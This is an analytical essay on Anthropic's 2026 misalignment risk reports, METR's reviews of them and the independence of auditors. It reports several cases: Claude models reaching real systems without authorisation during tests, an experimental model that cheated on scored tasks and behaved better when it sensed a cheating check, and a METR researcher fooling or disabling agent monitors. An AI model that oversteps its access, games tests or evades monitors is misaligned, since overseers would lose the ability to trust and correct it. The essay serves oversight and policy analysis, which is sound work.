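Anthropic's evidence for Claim 2 is that its models have misbehaved in worrying ways but appeared to be trying to complete their assigned tasks, with no sign of a hidden plan. The company had recently learned of several serious cases. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation and gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic had disclosed three of the four on 30 July.

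UK AISI reported another incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking challenge, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not reviewed those transcripts when it published its risk report on 14 August. The 21% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers had set a hacking task and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. But Anthropic should have marked Claim 2 as provisional, because it rated the harm from known misalignment before reviewing a known case.

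Anthropic supports Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, with four weaker arguments. It trained earlier models in similar ways and found no such misalignment in them. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave broadly, the misbehaviour was easy to spot, though Anthropic became less sure of this argument after models at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic also thinks its actual training is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment unnoticed, and its alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour, found none.

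Anthropic rates each argument only as making the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so its conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on the arguments being at least partly independent. Suppose the chance of pervasive misalignment was 10% before any checks, a misaligned model would pass each of four checks 30% of the time, and a sound model would always pass. If the checks are independent, passing all four reduces the chance to about 0.1%. If a model that can fool one can fool them all, the chance falls only to about 3%. Anthropic's arguments are somewhere between these cases, because the deliberate-training experiments are a different kind of evidence from the rest, but the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both assume that Anthropic would have noticed a problem.

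Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment. It makes similar arguments and adds that a model would have to do many things right to cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic thinks current models cannot do. The blogger thezvi finds these arguments weak and largely an appeal to experience. He objects that the context that triggers misalignment could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

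One of Anthropic's own experiments supports that objection. Researchers trained an early version of the model Opus 4.8 to get high scores by any means. The model often cheated on tasks that mentioned a score or a grader, but it looked well behaved on other tasks. It also cheated significantly less on one coding test when the researchers described the test as a check for cheating. A tester who happened to choose the wrong tasks could have passed this model, though nobody suggests that the released models are like it.

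### Whether Anthropic would catch the problem

Claim 5, that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, rests mainly on a chain of four steps. A harmful model would probably have to try many times, some of the attempts would probably happen where Anthropic looks, Anthropic would probably notice at least one, and it would then probably fix the problem in time. Each step assumes that the previous ones have happened, so the probabilities multiply whether or not the steps are independent. If each step is 90% likely, the whole chain is 66% likely, and if each is 80% likely, the chain is 41% likely. Each step therefore has to be well over 80% likely for Anthropic to conclude that prevention is likely. The true probability of prevention could be higher than the product, because a model that tried only once might also get caught.

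The incidents are relevant to the third step. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 past test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and thezvi notes that it did so only after events at OpenAI prompted it. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. That result is reassuring about how many cases remain undiscovered, but the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which is not reassuring about how quickly Anthropic finds them. All four happened during tests, so they are weaker evidence about how quickly Anthropic would notice a problem in its everyday use of the models.

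Claim 6, that Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, has a more basic weakness. The misalignment would be unknown only if Anthropic's tests had failed to reveal it, and whatever caused that failure would probably also make the later safeguards less reliable. Claims 3 and 6 therefore tend to fail in the same cases, so multiplying their chances of failure overstates the protection. Anthropic partly allows for this by claiming only "somewhat likely", but thezvi would not claim even that much.

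The last two claims concern what the calculation leaves out. Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient, essentially because Anthropic thought hard about the possibilities. thezvi objects that ruling out eight dangers a company has prepared for is little evidence against a ninth. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low, because such sabotage would be hard to hide and few people would want a catastrophe. But someone could tamper with a model for a modest aim, such as favouring one company, and accidentally cause much greater harm.

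Anthropic lists four limitations. The models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each limitation except sudden change would weaken several claims at once. It would have been useful for Anthropic to work out what the overall rating would be if each were true.

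### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published ratings changed slowly until August.

| Report | Main models | Rating of risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

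In the pilot, Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. By April 2026, Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively covered up what they were doing. The company called this behavior undesirable but did not think it significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

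Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

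Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise a risk estimate. Suppose Anthropic has an argument that puts the risk at 0.1%, is 95% sure the argument is right, and thinks the risk would be 10% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, mostly because the argument might be wrong. If an incident lowered Anthropic's confidence in the argument to 90%, the overall risk would rise to about 1.1%, even if every step of the argument still looked sound.

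The overall rating of "very low" is harder to reconcile with Claim 8. Blogger thezvi points out that if the risk from deliberate sabotage alone is "low", the total cannot be lower than that. thezvi would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

The ratings, like JPMorgan's VaR figures, are also hard to compare because what they measure has changed. In the February assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of catastrophe, but the August definition excludes honest mistakes. The rating went up even though the definition had become narrower in this respect.

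In August, Anthropic also raised an older rating in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The change is not a new rating for misalignment. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely. The February report had overlooked the contractor platforms altogether, which affects how far readers should trust a developer's account of its own safeguards.

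### What would separate the two words

Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low" or "low", according to thezvi. After the pilot, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) wrote that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low", although Anthropic had called it "very low".

Suppose "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year and "low" meant 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would not show which was right, since that would happen about 99% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. The evidence has to come from less severe events that are much more likely if the risk is higher.

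Anthropic could name those events in advance, so that it couldn't decide afterwards that an awkward one doesn't count. The list could include a confirmed case of a model hiding a harmful action from its developer, which would contradict Claim 1. It could also include a serious incident that outsiders discovered before Anthropic did, or a model reaching a set score on the tests of covert skills. The April 2026 assessment had a section on observations that could change the rating, and the list belongs there.

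The August decision is hard to judge by that standard. The incidents were serious, and raising the rating was a sensible response. But no rule linked such incidents to a rating, so people inside Anthropic could, and apparently did, reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### Reviews from inside the company

Anthropic attached two reviews to the pilot, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic (2025) says it let both sets of reviewers read the passages removed from the public version and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. Both agreed with the pilot's assessment of the risk level but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

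The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, had the expertise that effective challenge requires. Bowman and colleagues report that drafting the pilot and working with both review teams led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. A bank examiner would count this as some evidence that the reviewers also had standing. The internal team continued this work, and METR (2026) mentions a draft of that team's review of the Opus 4.6 report.

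An internal review can establish that the public argument matches what the company knows, at least as far as the reviewers looked. It is also good at catching technical errors that outsiders lack the background to notice. It cannot show that the rating is free of the company's bias, because the reviewers work for Anthropic and probably share many of its assumptions about what its models can do. Banks accept employees as validators, so this doesn't disqualify the review, but banks also have supervisors who can ask to see the validation file.

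In August 2026 Anthropic also had a copy of its own model, Mythos 5, review the misalignment section. It gave the model access to internal Slack messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. METR's reviewers had less information, as they worked only from the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

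Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms:

- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a general description.

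The second criticism affects Claim 3, because a model that has seen a test during training may pass it without being any safer. Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile with more time, but it published the report anyway. A validator at a bank would have recorded each criticism as a finding, with an owner and a date.

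The criticisms are useful whether or not anyone trusts Claude, since Anthropic's staff can check them against the records. The praise is much weaker evidence, because Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the section assesses, and a misaligned model would have strong reason to call a reassuring assessment faithful. The review is least reliable if the model is misaligned, which is the case that matters most. It also cannot establish that nothing else is missing, because nobody has published how often Claude catches an omission.

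Anthropic could measure that by planting, say, 20 known omissions in a draft and counting how many Claude finds, much as PwC and Guardrails AI compared their automated graders with people in Singapore. If Claude found 16, readers would know that it misses roughly one in five omissions of that kind. Models from other developers could review the same draft and would be less likely to miss what Claude misses, although Anthropic might hesitate to give a competitor's model access to its Slack messages.

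### What the law requires

Anthropic began these reports under its own policy, but developers of the most capable models now also have legal duties to assess risk. In the EU, the details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with the act.

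A developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The law firm BCLP says the report describes how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, which could cause large-scale harm.

The code also contains the test of acceptable risk that Anthropic's risk reports lack. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance, usually as measurable levels of capability, and allows a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. This is an improvement on a rating with no pass mark, but the developer writes the criteria and can revise them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could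 "significantly help" people who wanted to make them to AI that can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic says the new version better tracks the danger it is concerned about. That may be true, but a regulator should ask whether a model would have failed the old test.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exemptions. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption avoids repeating tests on a minor update, but it would be risky if a model performed like its predecessor on standard tests and behaved differently when working alone for days. The second leaves a model without outside testing because evaluators are scarce, however dangerous the model is.

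California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), says developers can do this in a system card or model card, so the law does not require a separate document like Anthropic's. It does not require outside evaluators either, and a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

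| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Binding on covered developers |
| Main reader | The AI Office | The public |
| Timing | Before the model goes on the market | At or before release |
| Acceptable risk | Developer sets criteria and may proceed only if the model meets them | No limit in the law; developer applies its own framework |
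| External evaluators | Required, with two exemptions | Developer discloses their involvement |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the AI Office can enforce them against new models from August 2026 and against older models from August 2027. The National Law Review lists SB 53's duties to publish transparency reports and a safety framework as already in effect. California must review the law's definitions every year, so which developers it covers may change.

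A model that a company uses only internally, such as Model 2, gets less public scrutiny under both EU and California rules. The EU requires a Model Report before a model goes on the market, and California requires a public report before a model is released. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but lets them submit it confidentially. The public can read about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to include it in its risk report.

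## How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's staff and its own model both reviewed its risk reports, but readers have reason to discount their praise. The company also brought in METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time it agreed with Anthropic about how much risk the models posed but found weaknesses in the argument.

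In validation report terms, METR is the validator and Anthropic is both the developer and the approver. METR cannot stop Anthropic from deploying a model, and its reviews have come out weeks or months after Anthropic deployed the models.

### October 2025: the pilot

METR spent ten weeks reviewing the pilot report, which covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full draft and the version it planned to publish, along with sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence it had used to determine that Opus 4 was below Anthropic's threshold for dangerous autonomy.

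METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that would undermine the review if false. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its scores on the relevant tests. Another was that the company had told METR about any unusual technique it knew of that made the model much more capable. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

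An outsider cannot test for a technique it has never heard of, so this kind of checklist is worth copying. However, METR did little follow-up. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but completed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist did expose one error. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors that reasoning for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out and behave as badly as before. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

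METR's main objection was on the same subject. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning, such as recognising a test, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing it down. Opus 4 could therefore in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

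The reviewers graded each issue as minor, significant or critical, and a critical one would probably have changed the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues, and some of those are new, so Anthropic must have dealt with a fair number of the earlier ones. METR called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later in the review, which suggests that its apparent disagreement with Anthropic's rating came mostly from loose wording.

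### March 2026: tests that a model might recognise

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It again saw the full text, including five passages missing from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that the model might have recognised the alignment assessment as a test. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

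Anthropic could turn that suspicion into a rough measurement. Suppose outsiders find ten cases of misbehaviour by their own methods, and the assessment had already caught six of them. This suggests that the assessment catches about 60% of such cases. If it has caught 30 in all, the true total is about 50. Together, the assessment and the outsiders have found 34, so about 16 remain undiscovered. That figure is probably too low, because both will tend to find the obvious cases.

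METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

In the first half of 2026, a METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR (2026), the researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the researcher almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. The conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that models have to plan in writing, which METR had questioned in October.

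### May 2026: the right conclusion from poor evidence

In May METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on automated research and development. A model able to do research without people could advance a dangerous technology, or build its own successors, faster than anyone could respond. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

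Some of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

Small samples are a particular problem when a survey is used to find out what a model can do, because the people who matter are the few who have got the most out of it. If 2% of staff have found a way to make the model run whole projects, a survey of 20 people chosen at random has a 67% chance of missing all of them, and a survey of 100 has a 13% chance.

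A question's wording and coarse answer options can hide just as much. An employee asked "Could this model replace a junior researcher?" may say no because the model can't attend meetings, but might also say that last week's work would have taken three weeks without it. A yes-or-no question also groups someone who gains nothing from the model with someone who works five times as fast with it.

METR made a related objection to the whole argument, that AI could greatly speed up research before it could take over the work completely. Anthropic had not allowed for this possibility, which turned out to be the more pressing one.

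Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. This would hardly matter in a survey of thousands, but it can change the result of a small one. If a company asks 20 people whether a model could do their job, and 19 say no and one leaves the question blank, reporting 20 noes gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of staff who would say yes. If the person who left it blank would have said yes, the bound rises to about 22%, and the company can no longer say that everyone agreed. People sometimes skip a question because the honest answer is awkward, so it is unsafe to count a blank as a no.

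METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

Invented numbers show how little the survey might have contributed. Suppose the chance that the model could automate research was 5% before anyone looked.

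| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the model can automate research | Chance of seeing it if it cannot | Estimated chance that it can, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed says no | 60% | 90% | 3.4% |
| Outside tests and months of public use reveal nothing | 20% | 98% | 0.7% |

Without the survey, the later evidence would have lowered the chance from 5% to 1.1%. A validator who wrote only "we agree that the risk is very low" would be crediting the survey with reassurance that came mostly from other evidence.

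The distinction matters for the next model. Months of uneventful public use are evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. When it decides whether to release a more capable one, it will have only the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate. A bank's validator who received this report before launch should have objected, even if they expected the model to be harmless, because the developer had not shown that it was.

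METR's earlier review had a good format for keeping the two judgements apart. In its tables, METR rated each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement with the claim. Other validators could easily adopt those three columns.

METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. It published one review of the report as first received and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR advised readers to use the original review. This was sensible because a developer can repair a report after criticism, and readers who see only the repaired version will not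 learn how good the first attempt was.

### 20 October 2026: misalignment

The review of the August argument on misalignment was the lightest of the five, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

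A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities can't be carried over to a stronger model. Anthropic trains stronger models several times a year, so it would need to show either that each new one still lacks the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards would work even if the model had them.

Some of the examples that Anthropic left out of its public report also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The missing passages would have made a careful reader more worried, although readers often assume that redactions cover neutral material, such as technical details that competitors would like to have.

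### 5 November 2026: a threshold and a doubling

METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that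 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true value was above 2. Also, if a company waits until it is confident that it has crossed an early-warning threshold, the threshold no longer gives early warning.

In the second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the acceleration itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a person-year in total. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff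 numbers and the use of AI.

Most of the METR team thought the models' progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

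The assessment also shows why METR distrusts staff surveys. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company's progress doesn't speed up by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the computers to run it. Anyone who had used the poll to estimate that progress would have overestimated it by a factor of about six.

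### The evidence that readers could not see

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, so METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

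Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the company has found a way to double its rate of progress, explaining how would help its competitors, and a faster race is one of the dangers the assessment covered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning. It noted that readers now had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

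METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more, because another expert who saw the same material might reasonably have said 1.4 times, and readers cannot check.

Readers are then likely to judge the result by whether it fits what they already believe. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the doubling consistent with the companies' own statements and took it as a sign that little time was left. A sceptic could just as easily dismiss the result.

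Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made the general case against relying on evaluators' private judgement. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, but AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Publishing the evidence would let many researchers debate it and develop better methods, while a private review produces one opinion and teaches outsiders very little.

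Anthropic could partly achieve this without helping competitors much. It could publish the redacted evidence after a year, when most of its commercial value will be gone, or let a second evaluator study the same material and report its own conclusions before seeing METR's.

### Veto, redaction and the embedded team

The terms of METR's work changed as much as its findings did.

| Engagement | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over publication | What happened |
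|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full draft, sample data, written answers, staff interviews | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the August report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and small changes to wording and method |
| 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |
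| Embedded team, announced 15 October 2026 | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team can use | No veto over risk analyses | METR is to publish its results |

In the pilot, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information and would not interfere with the conclusions. Anthropic kept to it. A year later, Anthropic had the right to veto the misalignment review but did not use it, although the review was unflattering.

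Even an unused veto weakens a set of reviews, because readers see only those the developer allowed to be published. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three harshest, the public would see seven that broadly agreed with the company. METR can say that Anthropic did not block a particular review, but the public might never learn of one that Anthropic did block.

A right to redact is less dangerous if the validator can say how much the redactions matter. Anthropic asked METR to do this for the pilot, and METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between secrecy and openness, and whether they were material to its assessment. It found them reasonable. The only material ones concerned how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR gave a similar assurance for its *Frontier Risk Report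 (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions.

In November 2026, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers would have seen a confident estimate with some supporting charts and no sign that most of the important evidence was missing. Every outside validation contract should include it.

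The biggest change in access came with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in which the company said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access so that evaluators could understand its systems about as well as it does. The team has six people, company hardware and a place to work, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

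Embedded evaluators can look for what nobody thought to show them. The reviewers of the pilot could ask about training pressure because they already suspected it, but they had to wait for Anthropic to find the answer. Even the August to October assessment had limits of this kind, since Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR worked from records and interviews without testing the unreleased models itself. (METR had not asked to test them.)

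The November documents show that a company can give up its veto and still limit what readers see. It can allow every conclusion to be published but remove the evidence, so the terms on redaction now matter more than the veto did.

Preparing records for an outsider can be useful even before the outsider reads them. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, which its own search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

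### How independent METR is

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These financial rules are strict, since most auditors collect a fee from the company they audit.

Critics have raised concerns beyond the fee. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, wrote that the new access raised questions about independent oversight. Gyges (2026) had already flatly answered no to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

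Gyges begins with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

The second complaint is about indirect funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which those companies sell. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under an earlier name, Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended this connection, but points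 out that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded.

METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. And METR has no legal powers, so Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

The complaint about free tokens is the weakest of these, at least for the reviews themselves. Evaluating Claude requires using it, and METR used its tokens in the 2026 assessment mostly for data analysis. Free tokens for METR's other research would be a greater concern, because METR would then have something to lose by offending Anthropic. METR could answer this complaint by publishing how many tokens it receives and how it uses them.

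The social ties between METR and Anthropic are harder to dismiss. People who understand how an AI company might fool itself have usually worked with or near the people who build the models, so excluding everyone with friends at Anthropic would leave METR short of expertise. But METR could keep people with close ties to Anthropic off the team that reviews the company. Gyges suggests that an accounting firm publicly review METR for conflicts of interest, which would be cheap and would resolve more doubts than another statement from METR.

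METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. It told readers that a survey was inadequate, that monitoring was weaker than it looked, and that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold the company said it had not crossed. It also corrected Anthropic's account of its own training.

But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time. An honest reviewer would do that if the risk really was low, and a timid one would too, so the five reviews don't show which METR is. A better test will come when METR thinks the risk is high and Anthropic has a valuable model ready to release.

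Gyges is right that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails. A US bank cannot dismiss its examiners, who can act against unsafe practices without its consent. METR is more like JPMorgan's Model Review Group, though even that group could refuse to approve a model. METR's only sanction is publicity, which is weaker when the company controls the evidence.

METR also publishes its reviews late. Its view of the July models came out in November, 113 days after the date it applied to. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's research had been moving at about twice its old speed during that time. As Brinsa points out, if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen during the delay before outsiders learn about the model. Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by reporting on a model as soon as staff begin to use it.

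Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early talks with other organisations. Having more evaluators would make it less convenient to drop a troublesome one, but only if some of them examine the same questions as METR. A contract could protect METR more directly, for example by guaranteeing access for two years and requiring Anthropic to publish its reasons for ending the arrangement early. METR still could not stop a release, but Anthropic would find it harder to drop METR for objecting to one.

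## Who appoints and pays the validator

METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it works there by invitation. Most outside auditors have less freedom, because the company they check both chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who appointed and paid the auditors who checked factories' pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

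### How Gujarat's audits worked

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed a false report.

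Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

### What the experiment changed

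The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
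- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison. The percentages below are based on the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

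| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

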